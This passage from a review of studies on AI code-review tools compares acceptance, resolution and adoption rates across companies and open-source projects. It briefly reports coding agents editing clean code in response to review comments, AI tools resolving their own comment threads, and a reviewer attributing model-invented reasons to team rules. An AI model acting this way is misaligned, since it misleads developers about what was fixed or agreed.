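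A reply from the tool occasionally changed a developer's mind. CodeRabbit's tool recommended that one developer test whether a shortened dataset still started and ended at exactly the same times as the original. The developer refused and then explained that an exact test would fail because of rounding. The tool suggested a version that allowed a difference of 0.02 seconds, and the developer added it. Such cases seem rare. Among the AI comments that developers had not addressed, the researchers found only 50 replies, and in 64% of these the developer defended the existing code.

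### Comments that only ask a question

Human reviewers often phrase a suggestion as a question. Kazemi, Lamothe and McIntosh (2025), in *Interrogative Comments Posed by Review Comment Generators*, examined whether language models do the same. They had several models comment on past changes to Gerrit, an open-source code review tool, and compared the results with the original reviewers' comments.

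About 40% of the human comments contained a question, compared with 48% of those from Meta's LLaMA2 and 65% from DBRX, another openly available model. In a smaller sample that the researchers sorted by hand, 63.1% of the human questions were really suggestions, such as asking whether a shorter command could sort a list, and 23.3% asked for information. Of GPT-4's questions, 72.9% asked for information or a justification and 14.5% suggested something. LLaMA2's questions leaned even further toward asking for information or a justification.

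A request for information gives the author more work than a question that contains a fix the author can apply. This may make the models' questions less useful, but the study can't confirm it because no author received them. Kazemi and colleagues also showed each model two sample comments, one of which was a question, which may have encouraged the models to ask more. The tools that teams use seem to behave differently. Zhong and colleagues found that nearly nine in ten AI comments on human-written code proposed a fix without asking anything.

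The models asked about unhandled errors more often than people did. They were the subject of 14.5% of GPT-4's questions and 20.5% of LLaMA2's, but only 2.9% of the human ones. Sun and colleagues found that developers were relatively willing to act on AI comments about error handling, so a tool might do better to state such problems directly than to ask about them.

### Why some threads stay open

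*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* also examines 470 discussions in which a developer replied to an AI comment but nobody resolved the thread. The researchers sorted all but four of these discussions into ten patterns. They also recorded whether the developer was core (one of the people who do most of a project's work) or peripheral (someone who contributes less).

| Pattern | Core | Peripheral | Total |
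|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the comment but left the thread open | 54 | 60 | 114 |
| Intentional design decision | 81 | 31 | 112 |
| Incorrect suggestion | 32 | 35 | 67 |
| Disagreed with or questioned the comment | 25 | 14 | 39 |
| Needed further discussion | 20 | 16 | 36 |
| Passed the work to an AI agent or a colleague | 24 | 7 | 31 |
| Put off until later | 16 | 9 | 25 |
| Acceptable trade-off | 13 | 6 | 19 |
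| Tool missed an existing fix | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Dismissed as low-value | 8 | 3 | 11 |

In about a quarter of the discussions, the developer had accepted the comment but not marked the thread as resolved. Resolution rates therefore exclude some accepted comments as well as including some refused ones. In another 23 cases, the developer told an AI agent to deal with the comment.

Developers most often rejected comments because of design decisions. One team had deliberately left out a check for missing data because, as a developer explained, "we'd like the runtime error instead". Comments in the "incorrect" group contained factual errors. In one, the tool warned that a change had removed some Java setup steps, and the developer replied that those steps had never existed.

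Zhong and colleagues found that faulty code was the most common reason developers didn't adopt a suggestion, ahead of disagreements over design. The two results are compatible, because a comment can identify a real issue and still come with replacement code that doesn't work. Both studies cover only threads with replies.

### Core and peripheral developers

By the counts in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, core developers had 228 discussions that did not end in acceptance, and 81 of those (about 36%) were about a design decision. The paper reports that core developers "rejected over 72% of comments" because of intentional design decisions, but in its counts, 72% is the share of design-decision discussions that involved core developers (81 of 112).

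The groups still differ in the corrected figures. Peripheral developers cited a design decision in 25% of the discussions in which they did not accept the comment. They called the suggestion incorrect in 28%, twice the 14% for core developers. Someone who has worked on a project for years is more likely to know why the code is the way it is, but a newcomer can often spot a factual error without that history. The groups are small, so the percentages could easily change with another sample.

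Core developers had written the pull requests behind 78.1% of the Copilot comments that people resolved, 54.6% of Cursor's and 58.4% of Codex's. The researchers concluded that experienced developers do most of the work of acting on AI comments. They may be right about the amount of work, but these shares don't show that core developers are more willing to accept a comment. If core developers receive 78% of the comments, they will account for 78% of the resolved ones even if core developers and others resolve comments at the same rate. Comparing willingness would require the number of comments each group received, and the paper reports only the resolved ones.

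Peripheral developers were also more likely to accept a comment but leave its thread open. This happened in 33% of unresolved discussions with peripheral developers and 19% of those with core developers. A count of resolved threads may therefore understate how often peripheral developers take the advice.

Sun and colleagues do give rates, and these show the opposite pattern. They grouped authors by the number of commits they had already made to the project. Authors with up to 124 earlier commits addressed 16.1% of the specific AI comments they received, compared with 4.5% for those with between 320 and about 1,000, and 3.3% for those with more. The number of earlier commits was also the strongest predictor in the researchers' model of AI comments, ahead of which tool had written the comment.

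Experienced authors may ignore AI comments out of habit, or they may write code that gives the tools less to correct. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. These authors may also work on projects where everyone ignores the tool. The analysis cannot rule this out because its statistical model included only a few facts about each project.

Differences in author experience account for only part of the gap between AI tools and human reviewers. Human reviewers directed 79% of their specific comments at authors with up to 124 earlier commits, while the AI tools reviewed everyone and directed only 29% of theirs at this group. If the AI comments had gone to authors with the same mix of experience as the human ones, developers would have addressed about 15% of them instead of 9%. Human reviewers got more than 60% of their comments addressed in every group, including the most experienced.

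## Company deployments and field trials

A company can study AI review in ways that public records don't allow. It can require developers to label every comment, ask them what they thought of it, and give a tool to only some of them. But the people who evaluate these tools usually work for the company that built or adopted them, and Atlassian, OpenAI and Anthropic also sell the AI reviewers they report on.

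### Comments that go straight to the author

Beko's software division began piloting a review bot in November 2023, adapted from the open-source tool PR-Agent. By June 2024, ten projects were using it. Cihan and colleagues studied the three that had used it longest: an online shop for business customers, a management system and a platform for AI tools. Some of the researchers worked at Beko, but their university colleagues wrote up the results.

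The bot left an average of 3.65 comments on each pull request, while human reviewers left 0.28. From May 2024, Beko required authors to label each comment. Of 1,408 labelled bot comments on merged pull requests, authors marked 73.8% "resolved", which was supposed to mean that they had implemented the advice. They turned down the rest, marking 21.3% "won't fix" and about 5% "closed". The share marked "resolved" varied widely within the company, from 55% in the shop to 90% in the AI platform.

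Nobody checked the labels against the code, and Cihan and colleagues acknowledge that some developers may have marked comments "resolved" after ignoring them. The commit counts give some reason to suspect this. Developers made 88 commits after the bot had commented but before any person had, and another 69 after a person had commented. To address all of the roughly 1,040 "resolved" comments, each of those 157 commits would have had to cover six or seven on average, but the bot left fewer than four comments on a typical pull request. Unless the two counts cover different pull requests, many of the 73.8% of comments marked "resolved" probably were not fixed.

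The 22 developers and managers who answered a general survey were mildly positive about the bot. Fourteen thought it had slightly improved code quality. Respondents also rated how many of the bot's findings they could have made themselves, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (all). Ten answered 3 and six answered 2. Some complained about suggestions outside the scope of the task. Another said that every fix triggered a new review, whose comments were often redundant.

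One respondent feared that reviewers would stop looking for problems because "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it". The number of human comments does not show whether this happened. It fell from 0.37 to 0.08 per pull request in the management system, rose from 0.14 to 0.29 in the shop, and stayed at about 0.5 in the AI platform. Reviewers may also write fewer comments because the author has already fixed the obvious problems.

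Google's AutoCommenter, which checks code against the company's written guidelines, dates from the same period. In *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*, Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues (2026) cite an estimated resolution rate of about 40% for it, well below Beko's figure, even though each AutoCommenter comment pointed to a published standard. The difference may be due as much to how the two companies counted resolved comments as to how their developers behaved.

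### Comments filtered before the author sees them

Atlassian, which makes the code-hosting site Bitbucket and the task tracker Jira, ran its own AI reviewer, RovoDev, for a year in more than 1,900 of its repositories. The tool wrote over 54,000 comments. In *RovoDev Code Reviewer*, Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues (2026) counted a comment as successful if a later commit changed the code it was attached to. By this measure, 38.7% of the AI comments succeeded, compared with 44.45% of the human ones. This gap is far smaller than the gaps in public projects.

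The way RovoDev selects comments may explain some of this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafts comments from the code change, its description, the related Jira task and Atlassian's review guidelines. A second model discards drafts that don't fit the change. A third, much smaller model then discards those that seem too vague or unlikely to prompt an edit. Atlassian trained this last model on more than 50,000 earlier RovoDev comments, each labelled by whether it had led to a code change.

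The 38.7% therefore applies to comments that passed a filter trained on the same outcome the researchers measured. Developers benefit from seeing fewer comments they would have ignored. But the training labels don't distinguish a comment that developers ignored because it was wrong from one they ignored because the fix was difficult, so the filter may also remove warnings that deserve attention. Lin and colleagues' similar model for CodeRabbit would have held back about half of the useful comments.

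Atlassian made the reviewer generally available to customers in October 2025, so it had a commercial interest in the result. Most of the researchers worked for the company.

Goldman, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Types of Code Review Comments Do Developers Most Frequently Resolve?*, examined which of Atlassian's AI comments lead to edits. They randomly sampled 4,000 comments from June and July 2025 and used GPT-4.1 to sort them by topic. A comment counted as resolved only if a later commit changed the exact line it was attached to.

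| Topic | Comments | Line changed later |
|---|---|---|
| Readability, such as naming and layout | 1,354 | 43.3% |
| Bugs | 952 | 41.9% |
| Maintainability, such as tests and documentation | 1,333 | 36.2% |
| Design, such as how the code is organised | 361 at most | 28.6% |

Developers acted on comments about bugs almost as often as on comments about names and layout, which are usually much easier to fix. When Goldman and colleagues ran the tool on 300 merged pull requests, 18.2% of its comments were about bugs, compared with 6.5% of human reviewers' comments.

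The low figure for design is harder to interpret because reorganising code often means changing other lines or files, which the measure misses. GPT-4.1 also made many errors when sorting comments by topic. On a sample of 100 comments, its agreement with human labels had a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random sorting errors tend to make groups look more alike than they are, so they are unlikely to have created the gap between design and the other topics, but they make the smaller differences unreliable.

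### AI companies reviewing their own code

OpenAI runs an AI reviewer on every internal pull request. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments, often with the help of Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI trained the reviewer as part of its Codex models. It can search the whole project and run code, while many earlier tools were given only the changed lines and a little of the surrounding code.

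The company deliberately accepts that its reviewer will miss some problems in exchange for fewer false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as follows:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose an uncaught bug would waste an hour of work, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment with probability p of being correct then saves an average of 60p − 5 − 10(1 − p) minutes, or 70p − 15. This is positive whenever p is above about 21%, so a warning about a serious bug can be worth posting even if it is usually wrong. If the comment concerns a misspelt name that would waste only five minutes, the average saving is 15p − 15, which is never above zero, so even a comment certain to be correct saves no time. A tool whose comments are mostly ignored can still save time overall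 if the remaining ones catch serious mistakes.

OpenAI's reviewer examines a lot of code written by the same underlying model that it runs on. Developers changed the code after 46% of its comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% on those written by people. The company takes the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer still works on code from its own model, though it admits that the two kinds of pull request may differ. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance "a serious risk", because teams could start to treat a review with no comments as a guarantee.

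Anthropic's code review system uses several AI agents that look for bugs in parallel, check one another's findings and rank them by severity. It cannot approve a pull request. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share of the company's pull requests receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced the system. The system had findings on 84% of pull requests that changed more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 each, and on 31% of those that changed fewer than 50 lines.

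Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. This suggests that blatant errors are rare, but the figure may understate the error rate because engineers can ignore a wrong comment without marking it. The rise from 16% to 54% also doesn't show what engineers did with the extra comments. The most concrete evidence is a single case in which the system flagged a one-line change that would have stopped people logging in to a service. The engineer fixed it before the merge and said afterwards that they would not have caught it alone.

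Anthropic's reviews take about 20 minutes on average and generally cost customers $15 to $25 each, whereas Beko's bot cost about $0.48 per pull request in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell their review tools, and neither company reports how many comments its percentages are based on.

OpenAI also publishes an account of a trial at the monitoring company Datadog, which had Codex review every pull request in one of its largest repositories. Datadog's engineers had ignored earlier AI reviewers because they found them too shallow or too noisy, but many thought Codex's comments were worth reading. Sellers tend to choose satisfied customers for such accounts. The description of the earlier tools is more credible than the praise for Codex because it agrees with what developers say elsewhere. In interviews by Aðalsteinsson and colleagues at WirelessCar, an engineer said of automated checks that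 "if they're not good enough, you stop reading them".

### Reviews that authors run before opening a pull request

At the Japanese company GA technologies, developers can run an AI reviewer called Kleene on their own machines before colleagues see the code. Asada and colleagues, who built and operate it, analysed 942 sessions between July and September 2026, covering 555 pull requests. Use was voluntary, so the sessions come from developers who were willing to try it.

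Kleene records the comments it withholds, data that most studies of AI review lack. It instructs its model to withhold a comment unless the problem could cause a fault or lasting trouble, the problem could affect others who write similar code, and the reasoning is likely to persuade the developer. Of 13,287 draft comments, 7,697 passed this filter. The researchers assume that the developer saw these, though the system doesn't record whether they did.

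Asada and colleagues also tracked comments that Kleene based on rules a language model had drawn from human review comments on past pull requests. Kleene drafted 1,799 comments citing these rules, and 885 passed the filter. Of those 885, 190 (about 21%) had a recorded code change. In 51 of the 190 cases, Kleene was running in an automatic mode and may have made the change itself, without the developer deciding to. The researchers warn against comparing their rates with those for tools that comment on pull requests, because Kleene's users are acting on comments about work they have not yet shared.

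One of these rules began when a reviewer suggested setting a minimum and maximum length for a list of identifiers. The model turned this into a rule and added its own reason, that a list without an upper limit can use up a system's resources. Two months later, Kleene cited that reason when a different change sent a notification for every item in a loop, and a fix was recorded.

Such additions are common. In 12 rules, the researchers identified 56 passages that later comments cited as their reason. Only two appeared explicitly in the original human comments, 38 extended something a person had written, and 16 had no source that the researchers could find. A language model sorted the passages, although one researcher separately judged that all 12 rules contained added material. A developer who follows one of these comments because it seems to express the team's standards may be following the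 model's reasoning instead.

Ericsson, the telecommunications company, tried a simpler tool that developers could use from their code editor. It ran on small open models such as Llama 2, which are now well out of date. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson*, Ramesh, Bose and colleagues (2025) asked nine experienced developers to use the tool in their daily work for fifteen days. Two used it regularly, five sometimes and two only once. Four said it saved them time.

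When Ramesh and colleagues asked developers what was missing from unsatisfactory reviews, four said the tool sometimes just explained the code, three said it focused on irrelevant areas, and two said it got facts wrong. Nine people are too few for the proportions to mean much, though most of the complaints were about comments that may have been true but gave the developer nothing to act on. That problem needs a different fix from inaccuracy.

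### Comments that a reviewer can keep or drop

Reviewers at Mozilla and Ubisoft kept only about one in thirteen of the comments drafted for them by RevMate, a tool that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Impact of LLM-based review comment generation in practice* covers five weeks at Mozilla, which has large open-source projects such as Firefox, and six weeks at Ubisoft, whose code is private. The 59 reviewers were volunteers with an average of more than ten years' experience. They used RevMate in 587 reviews and could give a reason for ignoring a draft.

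| What the reviewer decided | Mozilla | Ubisoft |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 34 | 85 |
| Ignored, but useful as a tip for the reviewer | 39 | 94 |
| Ignored, but useful to the developer | 23 | 156 |
| Ignored as trivial | 151 | 178 |
| Ignored as incorrect | 142 | 184 |
| Ignored for another reason | 29 | 78 |
| Opened but not rated | – | 410 |
| Not sure | 8 | 33 |
| All | 426 | 1,218 |

Leaving out the "not sure" cases, reviewers accepted 8.1% of the comments at Mozilla and 7.2% at Ubisoft. They found another 14.6% at Mozilla and 20.5% at Ubisoft useful but didn't publish them. Some of these led the reviewer to look at part of the code more carefully. Others would have helped the developer before submitting the change, but the reviewer didn't consider them worth raising at that stage. A tool like Kleene, which developers run before review, would deliver such comments at a better time.

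Ubisoft's acceptance rate depends on how one treats the 410 comments that reviewers opened but never rated. The researchers counted these as ignored. Without them, the rate would be 11%. Mozilla's figure of 8.1% is less ambiguous because its system pressed reviewers to judge every comment.

Accepted comments appeared under the name "RevMate" at Mozilla and under the reviewer's own name at Ubisoft. The acceptance rates were similar, which is a hint that reviewers are not much choosier about comments that carry their own name. The evidence is weak, though, because the companies' systems also differed in other ways.

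Reviewers accepted about 18% of the comments that proposed refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does), but only about 5% of those about functional problems. Functional comments made up around four fifths of the total. At Atlassian, code authors acted on bug comments almost as often as on readability comments. Reviewers could be stricter than authors about functional claims because publishing a mistaken bug report wastes a colleague's time and may make the reviewer look careless. This explanation is tentative, since the tools and the ways of sorting comments also differed.

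RevMate came in two versions. One retrieved additional code from the project, and the other retrieved past review comments on similar changes. At Ubisoft, reviewers accepted a larger share of comments from the version with past comments (8.9% against 5.3%), but found a larger share useful in some way from the version with additional code (32.2% against 24.5%). The past comments may have helped the model imitate publishable comments, and the additional code may have helped it find problems.

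After a reviewer at Ubisoft accepted a model-written comment, the code's author was about as likely to revise the surrounding block of code as after a human comment. Revisions followed 73.9% of the 69 accepted comments and 73.2% of 1,211 human comments on other changes, though authors may have made some revisions in both groups for unrelated reasons. The accepted comments drew fewer replies (23.2% compared with 33.9%), probably because human reviewers ask more real questions.

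The close match shows how well the reviewers chose, since they had already discarded more than nine in ten of the draft comments. Multiplying the rates for the two stages shows that only about five of every 100 comments RevMate generated at Ubisoft were both accepted and followed by a revision.

The median reviewer at Ubisoft spent 43 seconds per review checking RevMate's comments. Reviewers spent about 28 seconds on each comment they accepted and 16 on each of the others. They accepted only one comment for every five reviews, so they spent roughly three and a half minutes checking comments for each one they accepted. Of the 37 participants who answered a survey, 24 said that RevMate slowed them down at least a little, and 23 said they would use such a tool at least sometimes outside the study. One who found it slower added that "my reviews are actually better now that I use the tool".

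### A review upfront or on request

RevMate gave every reviewer the same kind of help, whether or not they knew the code well. At WirelessCar, Aðalsteinsson and colleagues had ten developers compare two versions of their assistant, one that opens with a review and one that waits for questions. Each developer reviewed the same two pull requests from the company's code, one with each version. Both versions could search the code and the task description behind the change. The researchers varied which version went with which pull request, then interviewed the developers.

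Most developers preferred the version that presented its review upfront to the one that waited for questions, especially for large changes and unfamiliar code. They said the upfront review gave them an overview they would otherwise have had to put together themselves, and several thought it would help newcomers. Those who favoured the other version were thinking of code they already knew well or reviews they wanted full control over.

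Risk also mattered to one developer, who would let the AI "do most of the work" on a small change that posed no risk. Another was uneasy about starting from the AI's list, fearing they would focus on its suggestions and overlook other problems. The researchers had worried about this anchoring too. The same developer suggested a compromise in which the assistant first summarises the change, the reviewer then looks for problems alone, and only afterwards asks the assistant whether there are any more.

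The preferences are reasonable, but they conflict. Reviewers most wanted the upfront review for the code they knew least, where they are least able to notice what the assistant has missed or got wrong. Small changes can also be unsafe, as the one-line login failure at Anthropic shows.

The study shows what developers liked, but it did not measure whether either version made them faster or helped them find more bugs. The researchers built the assistant, sat in on the sessions and sometimes helped participants rephrase their questions, which may have made participants more polite about the assistant. Participants still criticised its long answers and slow responses, and one said it would be more useful to authors before they submitted a change than to reviewers afterwards.

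### Effects on the time that reviews take

Beko and Atlassian report opposite effects on speed. At Beko, the average time to close a pull request rose about 42%, from 5 hours 52 minutes before the bot was introduced to 8 hours 20 minutes afterward. At Atlassian, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues report that the median cycle time (how long a pull request takes from start to finish) fell by 30.8% and the number of human comments fell by 35.6%.

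At Beko, the change in the time taken to close pull requests varied widely between projects. It rose from 2 hours 48 minutes to 4 hours 38 minutes in the shop project and from about 20 to 31 hours in the AI platform, but fell by almost half in the management system, from 6 hours 6 minutes to 3 hours 7 minutes. Cihan and colleagues suggest that pull request authors needed time to deal with the extra comments. That is plausible, but the study had no similar projects without the bot for comparison, and much of its data came from the summer, when many developers were on holiday. For part of the period, pull request authors also had to label every comment before they could close a pull request, which would have added work however good the comments were.

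Although pull requests at Beko stayed open for longer with the bot, ten of the 22 developers who took the survey thought that it had sped up development, mostly by a little, and only three thought that it had slowed things down. Authors may have spent less effort on each problem even though their pull requests took longer to close.

Atlassian's improvement can be credited to RovoDev only to the extent that the compared pull requests were similar. The drop in human comments could mean that the tool saved reviewers some work or that they were looking less closely.

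Meta has better evidence on time because it ran randomised trials, but in those trials people wrote all the review comments and a language model wrote code to carry out what they asked for. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes the system. When a reviewer posts a comment, one model checks whether the reviewer is asking for a code change. If so, another model writes a fix. The system then tests the fix and shows it if it passes or if the reviewer approves it. The code's author decides whether to apply it.

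Meta was concerned that AI-written fixes might slow reviews down, so it first ran what it called a safety trial. For five weeks in October and November 2024, it compared reviews that included fixes written by GPT-4o with reviews that had no AI fixes. Both the author and the reviewer could see the fixes.

Pull requests with AI fixes spent 5.5% longer in review. A difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if the fixes had no effect. Reviewers spent 6.7% longer looking at each change according to the paper's results table, or 5.5% according to its text. The total time from submission to closure, which includes the author's own work, rose by 3.0%, but this increase could be due to chance.

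Meta withdrew the feature, which showed AI-written fixes for reviewers' comments, and asked engineers what had happened. Reviewers had felt responsible for checking the AI's code because it responded to their comments, so they reviewed both the author's change and the model's. Reviews took longer when the page showed more fixes, even if the reviewer neither approved nor rejected any.

For the second trial, in November and December, Meta hid the fixes from reviewers unless they chose to open them. Time in review was 0.42% longer than without AI fixes, and viewing time was 1.24% longer, but neither difference was statistically significant. The new design may still slow reviewers, but probably by less than the old one did.

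Code authors applied an AI fix for 10.7% of the comments that asked for a code change in the trial where reviewers could see the fixes, and for 10.5% in the trial where they could not. The reviewers' extra checking therefore did not noticeably increase take-up. It may have stopped some bad fixes, but Maddila and colleagues did not measure the quality of the code that was applied.

Meta then replaced GPT-4o with models trained on its own code and past reviews, and the rate rose to 16.1% and later to 19.75%. Both figures come from successive releases to all engineers, without a control group. The gain still likely reflects better fixes, because the new models also did better on a fixed set of past comments. In 68% of cases, the best of them exactly reproduced the human author's change, compared with 59% for GPT-4o.

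Google has a similar system for turning human comments into code. Alenezi reports that authors addressed 7.5% of reviewer comments by applying one of its suggested edits. This is a share of all comments, including questions and remarks that no edit could answer, so it is not directly comparable to Meta's higher rate. Google asks the reviewer to approve each fix before the author sees it, and similar extra work slowed reviewers at Meta. According to Maddila and colleagues, Google has not reported how much time this takes.

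## What adoption and resolution rates can show

Published figures for how often people act on AI review comments range from about 7% to more than 70%. These figures are compatible because they measure different events and have different sets of comments as their denominators.

### What each rate counts

A resolution rate is usually the percentage of all the tool's threads that were resolved, as it is in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*. Beko's rate covers only 1,408 of the 4,408 comments the bot wrote in the three projects, because Cihan and colleagues left out comments from before the labelling rule and those without a final label.

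An adoption rate leaves out every comment written only in prose. In Zhong and colleagues' data, the roughly 14,600 adopted suggestions make up 16.6% of all AI suggestions but 9.4% of the threads that AI reviewers opened.

Some companies only check whether the flagged line changed. *BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI reviewer with more than 12,000 weekly users at ByteDance. Its "Outdated Rate" is the number of comments whose flagged line later changed, divided by the number of comments that the people committing the code had seen. Unlike the adoption test, this measure doesn't require the new line to resemble the advice, so it also counts edits that people made for unrelated reasons.

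The remaining two measures cover only part of what happens to a comment. The acceptance rate from Lin and colleagues leaves out CodeRabbit comments that got no reply, and RevMate's rate measures only whether the reviewer decided to use a draft.

| What counts as success | Out of | Rate | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author labelled the comment "resolved" | 1,408 labelled comments | 73.8% | Beko |
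| Someone resolved the thread | 45,668 Copilot comments | 72.9% | Python projects on GitHub |
| Developer replied favourably | 31,073 comments with a reply | 36.4% | GitHub projects using CodeRabbit |
| Someone changed the flagged line | Comments that committers had seen | 26.7% | ByteDance, code in the Go language |
| Suggested code reached the merged code | 88,011 code suggestions | 16.6% | 300 GitHub projects |
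| Reviewer used the draft | 1,185 drafts, without the "not sure" cases | 7.2% | Ubisoft |

### One batch of 100 comments

An invented example shows how much the rates can differ for the same developer behaviour. Suppose an AI reviewer leaves 100 comments on pull requests that are all later merged, and 60 of the comments include a code suggestion.

| What the author did | Comments | Thread resolved | Suggested code merged | Flagged line changed | Replies |
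|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied the suggested code | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Fixed the problem another way | 15 | 15 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Agreed but postponed the fix | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Left the problem and resolved the thread | 45 | 45 | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| Ignored the comment | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 70 | 10 | 27 | 10 |

The resolution rate is 70%, and the adoption rate is about 17% (10 of 60). The changed-line rate is 27%, although eight of those edits had nothing to do with the comment. If the four authors who postponed a fix replied to say so, and the other six replies were objections, then four of the ten replies were favourable, a rate of 40%.

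The authors fixed 25 of the 100 problems because of the comments and agreed with at least four more. None of the rates gives either number. The changed-line rate comes close to 25% only because it counts eight unrelated edits and misses six fixes that authors made elsewhere, and these errors nearly cancel out. None of the 25 fixes shows up in the replies, because the authors who made them didn't reply.

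If the project requires all threads to be resolved before a pull request can be merged, the resolution rate rises to 100%, but developers still fix the same 25 problems.

If a tool drafts 100 comments, a human reviewer might forward eight of them to the code's author, who then fixes the problems raised in six. The reviewer's acceptance rate is 8%, the author's is 75%, and 6% of the original drafts led to a fix. A company could publish any of these figures as the tool's acceptance rate.

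### Closing a thread without repairing the fault

Alenezi distinguishes closing a thread, an administrative step, from fixing the fault. A fix also applies only to a particular version of the code, because a later edit can undo it.

Alenezi's example is a function called `parse_quantity`, which turns text into a number and should raise an error for zero or negative numbers. In the version under review, r0, the function accepts "-3" and returns −3, and a reviewer points this out. At r1, the author reformats the code. The comment becomes "outdated" because its line has changed, but the function behaves as before. At r2, the author adds a check that rejects negative numbers, so "-3" now raises an error, but zero is still accepted. At r3, the author moves the check into a separate helper function and makes it reject zero too, which completes the repair. At r4, someone edits the helper, and the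 main function accepts zero again.

Only r3 is completely free of the fault. Someone who judged by the changed line would have called the fault fixed from r1 onwards, and someone who re-ran the reviewer's example would have called it fixed from r2 onwards. The fault returns at r4 through an edit to the helper, so the original function still looks exactly as it did when it was correct.

To see how such shortcuts fail, Alenezi built 441 artificial histories from 12 kinds of fault in small Python programs and ran a fuller set of checks on each version to determine whether the fault remained. One shortcut was to count a fault as fixed once the commented lines had changed, and to keep that result for all later versions. It was wrong in 460 (72.9%) of the 631 cases where the fault remained.

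This figure equals Copilot's resolution rate only by coincidence, since it comes from synthetic histories and doesn't measure a real tool. It also depends heavily on which edits Alenezi put into the histories. Cosmetic edits, such as the reformatting at r1, produced 194 of the 460 errors, and without those cases the error rate would have been about 61%. The experiment shows which kinds of mistake are possible, but not how often they happen on GitHub.

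Re-running the code is a more reliable way to tell whether a fault was fixed than looking at changed lines, if the checks cover the whole problem. When Alenezi re-ran only the reviewer's example after each relevant change, 37% of the remaining faults passed as fixed. With three checks, the share fell to 11%.

Even careful checks can produce different results about whether a fault has been repaired. An AI agent wrote a second full set of checks without seeing the first, and the two sets produced different results for 92 of 1,284 versions. Some of the differences came from ambiguous comments, including one that left unclear whether a function was allowed to alter a list that another part of the program had passed to it. A human author who reads such a comment differently from the reviewer could fix the fault as they understand it and still not satisfy the reviewer.

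### Fixes and agreement that the rates miss

The changed-line shortcut also missed the repair in 41 of the 561 cases where the fault was gone, because the fix had added code around the flagged line without changing the line itself.

ByteDance's figures may contain this error. Someone changed the flagged line after 31.5% of comments about spelling mistakes, but only 18.9% of those about errors in algorithms or business logic. Developers may care less about the logic comments or find more of them wrong. But part of the difference may arise because the measure misses fixes made on other lines, which are often possible for logic errors but not for misspelt words.

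Adoption rates also don't count cases where code authors write their own fix. Zhong and colleagues found such fixes for 24.0% of the unadopted AI suggestions they sampled, all from threads with replies. If the same share held for all unadopted suggestions, these fixes would make up about 20% of all AI suggestions, more than the 16.6% that authors adopted.

Most AI comments get no reply, so researchers can say little about what developers thought of them. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments (about 7%) got a reply. *HalluJudge* (2026) reports developer feedback on 557 of 2,000 comments at Atlassian.

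Developers who give no feedback on a comment may still follow it. At Google, Vijayvergiya and colleagues found that developers clicked a feedback button, such as thumbs up or "Please fix", on only about 10% of AutoCommenter's comments in code review, while the estimated resolution rate was 40%. Most of the developers who followed the advice must have done so without clicking anything.

Developers left most comments in the CodeRabbit data unanswered, so the share they accepted is uncertain. In their replies, they accepted about 11,300 of the 332,693 comments posted, or 3.4%. If they also accepted every comment they didn't answer, the share would be 94%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the replies alone can't narrow the range.

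### Acting on a comment without trusting it

Developers can act on a comment without trusting it, so even a perfect count of repairs would not measure trust. A developer may make a harmless change because that is quicker than explaining why it is unnecessary. Under Beko's labelling rule, choosing "resolved" may sometimes have been the easiest way to finish.

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* reports that the pull request's own author, whose code the AI had criticised, resolved about 84% of the resolved threads. Pull request authors are well placed to know whether they fixed a problem, but they also have the most to gain from having no open threads.

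AI agents alone had resolved about 1,600 of the threads in that study, roughly 4% of all resolved threads. This share may grow, since Alenezi notes that Copilot can now resolve comments automatically, using a method GitHub has not published. A resolution rate that includes threads resolved by AI partly reflects the tool's assessment of its own comments.

AI agents also edit code in response to comments. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), coding agents running on two Anthropic models received Copilot's reviews of 30 pull requests. Twenty-five had defects for the agents to repair, and Copilot's comments did not significantly change how often they succeeded. The other five were clean, yet each model edited the code in 12 of 15 runs. Some of these edits may have been improvements, because Copilot had commented on code quality. But a count of changed lines could record the edits as accepted advice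 even though no developer had judged the advice.

Low rates are just as hard to interpret as high ones. In manual checks at ByteDance, up to 75.0% of the AI reviewer's comments were correct, but the rate at which people changed the flagged lines in Go was only 26.7%. The two figures may not cover the same comments, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that people often left a line alone after a correct comment. ByteDance removes rules that produce correct comments but few changed lines. This spares developers some unwanted advice, but it can also raise the rate without making anyone more willing to follow the tool.

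Rates are most useful for comparing versions of one tool, in the same teams and with the same measure, because many of the errors in the rates then affect both versions alike. To learn about trust, researchers would also need to know which comments were wrong. A developer who accepts 70% of comments may have checked each one and found most of them sound, or may have checked none. A developer who didn't check would accept far more of the wrong comments than one who did, even if their overall acceptance rates were the same.

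## A controlled experiment with reviewers given an AI review

Unlike project records, an experiment can show what reviewers would have found without the AI's comments, because researchers can give the same program to several people, some with an AI review and some without. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers with an average of 11.4 years' programming experience. Twenty-eight were working professionals, and one was a former professional doing graduate study.

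### Six programs and three conditions

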